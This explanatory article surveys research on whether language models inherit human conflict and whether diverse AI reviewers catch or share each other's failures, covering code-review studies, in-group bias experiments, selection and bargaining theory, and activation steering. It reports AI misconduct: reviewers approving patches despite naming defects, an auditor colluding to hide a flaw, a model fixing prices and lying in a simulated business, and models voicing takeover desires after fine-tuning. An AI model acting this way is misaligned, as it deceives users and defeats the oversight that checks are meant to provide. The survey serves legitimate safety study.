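# Whether AI systems inherit human conflict, and whether disagreement among them makes them safer

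## The claim, the question and the terms needed to test them

Companies train today's AI systems on human writing, much of which records people quarrelling, taking sides and escalating conflicts. The inheritance claim is that the systems pick up these habits. A related question is whether AI systems that differ from one another catch each other's failures, or instead fail together, join forces or fight. This question matters in practice because software teams already use one AI system to check another's work.

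In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) that AI systems had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which gave 495 reviews of wrong patches. The models rejected the patch in 205 of these reviews, and named the defect in 146 of those. They approved it in the other 290. In 106 of these approvals they raised no concern, and in 111 they named the defect in their written feedback but still approved the patch.

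Missing a fault calls for better detection, while approving a patch despite a fault already described calls for a better rule about what should block a patch. The counts may be unreliable, because language models sorted the reviews into these groups and no person validated the sorting. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original fault report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Shen's company also makes a tool that puts every code change through this kind of reviewer.

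Reviewers can also make mistakes on correct work. The same three models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that a checker flags) of about 9%. When a reviewer rewrites the code instead of passing or failing it, its mistakes go straight into the finished program. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review each other's code on 116 programming problems. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired 3 faulty programs but broke 13 working ones.

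Both arrangements are checks, meaning that one system's output can expose or stop another's failure. A reviewer that passes or fails a patch is also a judge, a model or person that rates other models' outputs or decides between them. An ensemble instead combines the answers of several models, for instance by majority vote.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a system that first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Its developer then adjusts it to answer and act. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. Training improves these predictions by changing the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, states that pre-training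 uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. A model that has completed pre-training but has had no further training is called a base model.

To predict human writing well, a model must learn about rivalry as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short story that the model completed, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself. David puts his own ambition first and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model must in some form represent what each character wants and knows.

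Post-training is the later training that shapes how the base model behaves. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward answers that people rate highly, or reward answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Marks and colleagues describe this stage as mostly selecting and refining one character, the helpful Assistant, from the many that the base model can write. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

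An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps. An instance is one running copy of a model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Two instances of a model have the same weights, but their outputs can differ because they may receive different text and because the choice of each word usually involves some chance.

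### Three strengths of the inheritance claim

People who say that AI systems inherit human conflict may mean different things, and evidence for a weak version of the claim does not show that a strong one is true.

The weakest form of the claim is that language models can describe how people fight. A researcher can establish this by asking for accounts of real or invented conflicts and comparing them with the record or with what people plausibly do. The story of Linda and David is already evidence for it. But models do not always describe conflict well. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse*, Kryshtal (2026) put nine model configurations from four providers through 90 conversations about real armed conflicts, looking for failures such as denial of genocide or false equivalence between atrocities. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 47%. Five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time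 when international courts had already assigned responsibility and the user pressed for "balance". Such answers could inflame a dispute among people, but they do not show how a model behaves when it is a party to one.

A stronger form of the claim is that models reproduce conflict, meaning that they take sides or retaliate in situations where people would. Testing this requires an experiment in which the model is a participant. The researcher assigns it to a group, or gives it a rival or a provocation, and compares its behaviour with that in a control condition that lacks only that feature. The model's actions matter more than its words here, because a model that insults a rival team but then shares resources with it fairly has reproduced only the talk of conflict.

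Even a clear result would not prove that AI systems inherit conflict from humans, since conflict can also arise from incentives without any human example. Results from base models help on this point because these models have had no post-training. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that, for the eight models of the Pythia family, the ratios for solidarity with an in-group and hostility to an out-group were all between about 1.8 and 2.9, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Google's text-bison came out near 1 on both measures, so the bias does not appear in every language model. These results also measure only sentences, and a model gives up nothing by writing a sentence about "them".

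The strongest form of the claim is that models have a disposition to conflict, a tendency that persists across situations whether or not they call for it. A single hostile episode cannot show this, because a model that completes text may be continuing a quarrel that the experimenter began. The evidence would have to include hostile behaviour across unrelated tasks and rewordings, without an instruction to play a part, and in cases where hostility does not help achieve the assigned goal. Models that score high for hostility in one setting should also score high in another.

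*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) comes closer to this standard than most work. Models followed a majority less readily when the experimenters labelled it an out-group, even when the label was just Blue or Green, which gives no reason for distrust. The paper names human writing as the most likely source of this effect, but that is an inference from the pattern of results, and the experimenters still supplied the label.

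Two statements from developers sound like the strongest form of the claim, but neither singles out conflict. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short company post, states that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in AI assistants. *On the adolescence of technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pre-training. That range would include patience and forgiveness as well as spite, so the general statement doesn't establish which motives govern what a model does.

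### Disagreement, conflict, diversity and collusion

Everyday speech runs these four words together, and arguments about rival AI systems often turn on the difference.

Two systems disagree when they give incompatible answers or judgements on the same matter. In the Django study, Haiku at high effort rejected 5 wrong patches that Opus at medium effort accepted, and Opus rejected 7 that Haiku accepted. The systems reviewed the patches separately, and neither did anything to the other.

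Conflict means two systems act to defeat or harm each other's aims. Suppose two companies each send an agent to buy the last stock of a component, and one agent files false complaints to get the other's account suspended. This is conflict even if the agents agree about every fact, including the component's worth. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. The narrower sense suits the inheritance claim better because that claim is about hostility, and agents can fail to reach a bargain without it.

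Diversity means difference between models in developer, data, design or behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ in developer, because Anthropic made one and OpenAI the other, but they may still behave alike. Different companies may collect much the same text from the internet, and a developer can train a "student" model directly on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Only measurement can show whether models from different developers give independent answers.

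Collusion occurs when systems meant to check each other cooperate against the people who rely on the check. For example, an auditing agent might find a hidden flaw in another agent's work and, at that agent's request, leave it out of the report. The approval alone cannot show whether the auditor colluded or honestly missed the flaw, because the flawed work passes with a clean report in both cases.

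AI systems from rival companies can still miss the same problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares three review tools, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, with human reviewers of agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. The human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns. All three tools missed at least 1,653 of them, and the tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete hard for the same customers, overlooked largely the same ones. The best tool found 2.2% of the concerns that depended most on judgement. Most of the missed concerns appear not to have been trivial, since the files' authors acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of the concerns the tools caught. The researchers had used such action as one sign that a concern was sound, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either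 figure alone.

Correlated failure would produce this pattern. Failures are correlated when systems fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would. The overlap alone does not prove correlation, because three independent reviewers that each miss nearly everything will also miss most of the same things. A test has to compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

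AI systems can disagree without being in conflict. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had models look for them in separate sessions. When the reviewers were fresh sessions of the same model, only 52.2% of the errors found by either session were found by both. Between different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. The same-model records are hard to verify because they contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run of doubtful origin. Still, the result is consistent with randomness in word choice, which can lead copies of a model with the same weights and no opposed aims to produce different reviews.

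### Why the claim and the question belong together

The two are logically separate. Models could inherit human conflicts and still make independent mistakes, or they could have no conflicts and make the same mistakes. But training data links the two. If most developers use the same body of human writing, their models could learn common ways of quarrelling and common mistakes from it. Hammond and colleagues list both dangers separately, with "undesirable dispositions from human data" under selection pressures and "homogeneity and correlated failures" under network effects.

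In the Django study, familiar text may have weakened a check. Given only the fault reports, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official repairs, excluding lines that appeared in the reports. This is a strong sign that the repairs were in its training data. When it reviewed patches at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong ones where it could recall the official repair in full, against 31% where it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the repair it remembers and accept whatever looks similar. They also warn that the cases it remembered well may simply have been harder to review. If the first explanation is right, a second model trained on the same repair could make the same mistake.

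Group loyalty could weaken a check more directly. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents playing assigned characters received answers from a peer in their own group and a peer outside it. They readily adopted a correct answer from the peer in their own group. When only the outsider was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often did hardly better than when both peers were wrong, while a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, showed less of this bias. Researchers call it conformity when a model changes its answer because others disagree, rather than because of their reasons. Conformity within a group and disregard for outsiders would both lead agents to ignore correct objections, and the reviewer who differed most from the group would be the most likely to be ignored. Distrust of outsiders could also help when the outsiders are wrong, so its net effect depends on how often each side is right.

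Writers differ on what to expect from groups of AI systems. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that several AI reviewers, possibly built on different models, can replace human inspection if they must reach consensus, but concedes that the model writing the code and the one reviewing it may share blind spots if they come from the same family. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* holds that collusion tends to become harder as AI systems become more numerous and diverse and their roles more adversarial. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* expects highly capable systems in such roles to look for ways to collude and divide the gains among themselves. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents may come into conflict even when each serves its own user faithfully, because the users' interests diverge.

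## How human conflict could reach a model, and how conflict could arise without it

AI systems could come to fight one another for several reasons. A model may imitate quarrelsome people in its training text, competition may favour systems that spread at others' expense, and some situations make fighting rational for any kind of agent. Only imitation is inheritance in the ordinary sense. Removing quarrels from the training text will achieve little if incentives cause the conflict.

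### Imitation: learning from people who quarrel

According to Marks and colleagues, the characters that a base model learns to write include real participants in forum discussions and both real and fictional AI systems, as well as invented people like Linda and David.

The model does not settle on one character at the start. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a dialogue agent as holding a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and refining it as the conversation goes on. As a formula, with the sum running over the possible characters:

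P(next passage | conversation) = Σ P(character | conversation) × P(next passage | character, conversation)

Insults in a transcript can make a model more likely to write further insults, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to a hostile character and 90% to a conciliatory one. The hostile character produces an insult half the time and the conciliatory one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, one insult in the transcript raises the probability of the hostile character from 10% to 53%. A second insult raises it to 92%. The model now writes many more insults, although its weights have not changed. An apology would shift the probabilities the other way. Real models do not keep a list of characters, so this example simplifies the mechanism.

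Post-training narrows the range of characters further. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way, and training makes the assistant more like that character. This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not change in this wider way. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes it on request may just be following instructions.

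Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o's internal activity after training of this kind. The researchers found a pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The misbehaviour increased when they strengthened this pattern and decreased when they weakened it. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour drew on characters the model had already learned.

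A developer could therefore select a quarrelsome character by accident. An agent that earns rewards for winning negotiations through deceit might become more deceitful in other work. Marks and colleagues say a different risk follows from their account, that a model could portray its assistant as resenting mistreatment and taking revenge on its developer.

Amodei's remark about humanlike motivations follows the same line of thought and comes from his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

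None of this implies that models will be aggressive on balance, because they also learn to predict the peace treaties, court judgments and letters of apology that people write. Published writing may overrepresent conflict, since newspapers report strikes more often than ordinary working days, but a model responds to its current context rather than to the average of its training text. A model that imitates people should be hostile where people would probably be hostile and compromise where they would probably compromise. Expecting net aggression requires a further reason, such as evidence that agents will mostly work in settings that resemble quarrels, or that post-training tends to select combative characters.

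### Selection: competition between systems

Competition could make systems harmful even if no model imitated anyone. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection can occur without genes. It needs three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies adapt them to different uses, developers copy earlier systems or reuse their designs and data, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

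Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in frequency. In the simplest case, where copies keep the trait unchanged, it reads:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the strength of the trait in each system, w is the number of copies each system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The trait then becomes more common, whatever its effect on others.

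Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options and so generally performs better. Suppose these agents start as 10% of all agents in use, and companies copy them 10% more often than the law-abiding ones each time they replace their systems. After about 23 rounds of replacement, they make up half of the total, even though no one decided that agents should break the law.

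Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour increases their own spread, often at the expense of others. They don't need selfish intentions. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more offspring than one that spares them, even if it doesn't plan to. His definition is much wider than conflict, since it can cover an AI system that takes over a person's job. It also includes nepotism, so two instances of one model that protected each other from replacement would count as selfish. Selection could therefore encourage collusion between copies as well as conflict between rivals.

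The argument is weakest in its step from competition to selfishness. Hendrycks lists both usefulness and the appearance of usefulness among the traits likely to spread. People have bred dogs for obedience for thousands of years, and customers could likewise favour AI systems that behave well. The outcome depends on whether customers can tell good behaviour from its appearance and on who pays for the harm. If an owner pays more in fines for an agent's lawbreaking than the lawbreaking earns, law-abiding agents spread faster and the covariance changes sign. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, but he thinks it would need to happen on an unprecedented scale.

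### Structure: how agents without human traits could fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states go to war when fighting harms both sides. Whatever a war decides, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid the losses. Fearon concludes that a good explanation has to show what prevents such an agreement. His model doesn't include hatred or pride, so it can apply to software agents as well as governments. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, similarly applies game theory to people, companies, states and AI systems.

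Suppose two agents, A and B, want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each of them 10. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each agent, so each prefers any share above 40 to fighting. B gets more than 40 when A gets less than 60, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting.

If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range equals the combined cost of fighting. Unequal strength moves the range but doesn't close it. If A has a 70% chance of winning and fighting costs each side 10% of the prize, A's share in a peaceful deal lies between 60% and 80%. The formula assumes that the two sides can divide the prize freely and are indifferent to risk. If they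 dislike risk, the range widens.

Disagreement about strength can remove the bargaining range. If each agent believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55, and the two demands total 110, more than the prize of 100. Fearon considers this only half an explanation. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they would gain from sharing what they know. But each can also gain from lying about its strength, and this stops them from sharing.

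For example, suppose A makes B one final offer without knowing whether B is strong or weak. A strong B would win half the time and needs 40 to stay peaceful, while a weak B would win only 30% of the time and will settle for 20. If A offers 40, B accepts either way and A keeps 60. If A offers 20, A keeps 80 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, and that fight is worth 40 to A. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 to A on average, which is more than the 60 it would keep by offering 40. If A is rational, it therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of a fight. A strong B cannot prevent the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak B would announce the same thing to get the better offer.

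In this example, whether a fight occurs depends on which kind of opponent A happens to face. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later reply to Fearon, builds on this point by arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether any particular war breaks out depends partly on chance.

Even agents that know each other's strength perfectly can fight if they cannot trust each other's promises. Suppose the prize is worth 100 this year and another 100 next year, the winner of a fight this year keeps both amounts, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to B. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 140 in total and B 60.

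Such a deal requires B to hand over 40 next year, since A can receive no more than 100 this year. But by next year a fight will be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to B, so B will not give up more than 20. A can therefore expect at most 120 from peace and does better by attacking now. B would like to promise A the full 40 but cannot make the promise believable. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and traces some preventive wars to it.

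He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. The parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts.

These problems would affect software agents differently from states. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, whereas two agents inside one company have an operator who can inspect their records and shut either of them down. Agents that belong to different companies may have no common operator. Their relative strength could also change quickly, because a company can start thousands of new instances much faster than a state can raise an army, and such rapid shifts make promises hard to believe.

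### Whether machines need an evolved drive to dominate

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, reject the idea that machines will want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition with it, since a chess program can beat every human player without having any goals outside the game.

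The argument is weaker for models that learn from human text. It assumes that a drive can arise in a machine only if the machine evolved, but the people who wrote the training text did evolve, and they described their ambitions at length. In a small example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 was about to name a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal, which is common in stories about AI takeover. The model had almost certainly learned it from text about dangerous machines.

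Zador and LeCun could answer that writing about a secret goal is different from having one, especially when the experimenter wrote the opening words. That is a good objection, and it applies to much of the evidence for imitation. But post-training can also produce something closer to a lasting preference. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, solving an easy dice problem or writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's words rather than reply to them. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

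The preference therefore came from post-training, and it affected the text even when the model was not writing as the assistant. This preference was against harm, but the same kind of training might install a worse one by mistake.

The claim that AI never evolved may also go out of date. If Hendrycks is right, competition already exposes AI systems to a form of selection, though it works through customers and developers rather than births and deaths. And conflict does not require an inborn lust for power, which Zador and LeCun give a reason not to expect in machines. The agents in Fearon's model want only a larger share of the prize. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing any human games, so reward alone can teach a system to defeat an opponent. Even Wikipedia's simple editing programs, which had no instincts and no human examples to copy,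 have repeatedly undone one another's changes.

### Predictions that could tell the routes apart

Imitation, selection and structure can all lead to the same hostile act, so observing a single act will seldom reveal its cause. The three causes should produce different results when a researcher tests a base model, changes the training data or changes the incentives.

| Route | Base models | Changed training data | Changed incentives |
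|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Hostility appears before post-training, wherever the text sets up a quarrel | Hostility rises and falls with the number of hostile characters in the text | Some hostility remains where it gains nothing |
| Selection | No special hostility, since customers choose among finished products | One developer's improvement fades if less restrained rivals win its customers | Penalties work slowly, by changing which systems spread |
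| Structure | No prediction about base models as such; any capable agent would fight in the same situation | No effect while the agents' goals and situation stay the same | Enforceable promises or proof of strength reduce fighting at once, with the same weights |

The most direct way to test imitation is to change the training data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better. Neither selection nor structure would predict that result. But the experiment concerns misbehaviour in general, and a model could become less obedient or less honest without becoming more inclined to fight other models.

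Changing the incentives is a less clear way to tell the routes apart. Human writing shows people backing down when a fight would harm them too much, so a model that imitates people should often do the same. If models become less hostile when hostility brings them larger losses, either imitation or structure could explain the change. Situations in which models gain nothing from hostility are more informative. In one such situation, models distrusted a group labelled Blue or Green, which fits imitation well.

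A case that Marks and colleagues mention shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. In a simulation, an experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and the model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing a ruthless trader like those in many novels, or it may have worked out that these methods were profitable. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the simulation with honesty made more profitable, and compare the model with a system that had learned the same business through rewards alone, without human text.

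The causes can also combine. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he blamed this disagreement on moods with no basis in fact. Fearon discusses Blainey's view but leaves such moods out of his own theory because they are irrational. A language model, however, could learn overconfidence from the people who wrote its training text. Two evenly matched agents that each put their chances of winning at 65% would each demand 55, where accurate ones would settle for a little over 40, so they would fight over a prize they could have shared.

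## Experiments on group favouritism and hostility in language models

If models learn to quarrel by imitating people, base models should already take sides, and their bias should rise and fall with the hostility in their training text. Group favouritism is a convenient way to test both predictions because it is easy to produce in people. In classic studies called minimal-group experiments, psychologists sorted people by something trivial, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the participants immediately favoured their own group.

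### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Tiancheng Hu and colleagues applied the idea to 77 language models in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, first posted in October 2023 and published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. Each model wrote at least 1,000 sentences starting with "We are" and 1,000 starting with "They are". Base models received only those two words. Chat models tend to answer such a short prompt with the same few sentences, so they also received a random sentence from the web as context. A separate program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

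The researchers computed two ratios, adjusted for the length and vocabulary of the sentences:

in-group solidarity = odds that a "We" sentence is positive / odds that a "They" sentence is positive

out-group hostility = odds that a "They" sentence is negative / odds that a "We" sentence is negative

Odds ratios look larger than the underlying differences in percentages. For example, if 40% of a model's "They" sentences were positive, a solidarity ratio of 1.93 would mean that 56% of its "We" sentences were positive.

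| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models that continued the bare words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human writing from four web collections | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Three model families before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same families after that training | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Models in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

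Of the 56 models that continued the bare words, most of them base models, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. For about three quarters of them, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the bias from that in the human writing. Imitation would explain this match well, since a system that learns to predict web text should produce roughly this result. But the researchers compared the models with what people write online, which may be harsher or kinder than how people treat one another.

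Post-trained models were less biased, with ratios mostly below 2, and several showed no significant bias. When Hu and colleagues compared related models, those trained on instructions showed less hostility but not less solidarity, while those trained on human preferences tended to show less of both. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the preference-trained models had also received the longer prompt, which could have a considerable effect by itself. Google's text-bison, for example, showed neither bias with the bare words but more of both with the added context.

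In the part of the study most useful for the inheritance claim, Hu and colleagues further trained three families of models, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The hostility ratio more than tripled. After training on the Republican posts, the smallest GPT-2 model continued "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

The researchers then repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 with some sentences removed. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", reduced the bias only slightly. Removing all of both kinds left the model about as biased as it was before training on the tweets, or less so, and its solidarity ratio fell almost to 1. This is direct evidence that a model acquires group bias from its training text, but the result is narrow because the researchers removed much the same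 kind of sentence that they later counted. They also lacked the resources to train models from scratch, so the experiment only approximates a change in pre-training. The experiment with descriptions of malign and benign AI that Marks and colleagues cite did change pre-training, but it did not measure group bias.

In real conversations, users were more hostile to out-groups than the models were. The models may have picked up some of their bias from the users' messages.

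All 77 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar differences between "we" and "they" in Chinese models. Training on instructions often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone, but the tendency to produce more toxic language about outsiders was more persistent. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, covered 240 social groups and found that the bias persisted in real conversations and might be stronger there.

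### Agents that divide points between groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, studied actions rather than sentences by having agents divide points. They ran 64 agents on one small model, gpt-4o-mini, told each agent it was a school pupil, and split the agents at random into two groups. On each turn, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. Option 1 favoured the first recipient most, option 13 favoured the second most, and option 7 treated them about equally. When the recipients were from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always the first recipient.

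The average choice was close to 7 when both recipients belonged to the same group, but fell to between 2.8 and 4.7 when they came from different groups, depending on how many points one recipient lost for each point the other gained. The agents favoured their own side even when this reduced the combined total. In one version of the task, option 7 gave both recipients 0, while option 5 gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. The average choice in that version was 4.67. The bias persisted in a check that reversed the order of the options, so it didn't come from a tendency to pick low numbers.

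The favouritism disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the average choice returned to between 6.7 and 7. The researchers suggest that the agents absorbed group bias from human data but also learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which takes effect when an agent believes it is dealing with a human. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. No humans took part, and the word "human" may instead have made the task look more like a test of good behaviour.

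These agents could not have kept the points they gave away. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examined whether an agent still favours its group when it loses something by it. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents at a time belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. Chen scored favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to an outsider, with 10 points available.

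With only a group label and no history, gpt-4.1-mini scored 6.2 when it could not keep points, but only 1.8 when it could. In all twelve models whose label effect exceeded 3 points when they could not keep points, the effect fell by about 2 to 7 points when they could. When Chen deleted the sentence telling gpt-4.1-mini that it would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen thinks a choice that doesn't affect what a model receives prompts it to act out its group membership. If so, tasks with such choices, like the one with the school pupils, overstate how far agents will go for their group.

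Experience had a larger effect than the label when giving had a cost. After ten rounds in which agents saw how others behaved, the favouritism of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rose by a further 7.8 points. This favouritism also extended to strangers with the same label who had never played. To find out what the agents had learned, Chen replaced the real histories with invented ones.

| Model | Label only, free choice | Label only, costly choice | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
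|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. In the last column, each group had generally favoured itself, but the insider in question had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The more capable models rewarded the generous outsider, while the smallest OpenAI models still favoured their own group. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed attachment to their group, and that they copy what its members do unless an individual's record is a better guide.

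However, copying cannot explain the first round, when no agent has seen any behaviour to copy. In the games without invented histories, the behaviour that agents copied came from their own earlier rounds. GPT-6 Astra opened with even splits, then saw only even splits, and stayed fair in 590 of 592 replies. Models that reacted to the label at the start probably created the norm they then followed. A small inherited bias could grow this way when agents interact repeatedly.

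Chen also had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the rest went along. On most models, the victim then kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points and did not give more to the other group. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the victim's favouritism towards its own group more than an apology did. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this favouritism later stood at 2.3 if nobody responded, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. This is consistent with copying, since a reprimand shows the victim what its group accepts. Agents could not take points from anyone in the game, so it can't show whether a victim would have retaliated.

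### Threat and an internal direction for hostility

An agent can favour its own side without wanting to harm the other. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied hostility in a simulated town. Its 25 inhabitants, all run on the model Mistral Small, belonged to two arbitrary groups, and each simulation covered three days. The researchers repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. In one version of the town, agents were told that the other group threatened their safety and resources, which the researchers called realistic threat. In another, they were told that it threatened their values and traditions, called symbolic threat. A third version included both threats and a fourth included neither. The researchers ran each version ten times.

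Realistic threat raised the hourly rate of hostile acts about twice as strongly as symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. Adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Friendly contact between the groups, which nobody had programmed, predicted less hostility in the following hour. A stronger preference for one's own group predicted later hostile acts, but hateful language did not, which is a reason for caution about tests that measure only what models write. However, words and acts were not clearly separate in this town, since one of the "hostile acts" was interrupting a discussion to attack the other group's motives.

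The researchers also looked for hostility inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read and affect what it writes next. Abdurahman and colleagues wrote 20 encounters between members of the two groups, such as a meeting in a café. They told the model to respond with hostility in some runs and calmly in others, and used GPT-4o to discard replies that did not fit the instruction. At each of the model's layers they then computed a direction, v:

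v = (average activation for hostile replies − average activation for calm replies) / length of this difference

Dividing by the length keeps only the direction of the difference. The researchers next gave the model 20 new encounters, without any instruction to be hostile and without any statement about threat. While it wrote each reply, they changed its activations in a few of the upper layers:

new activation = old activation ± α × v

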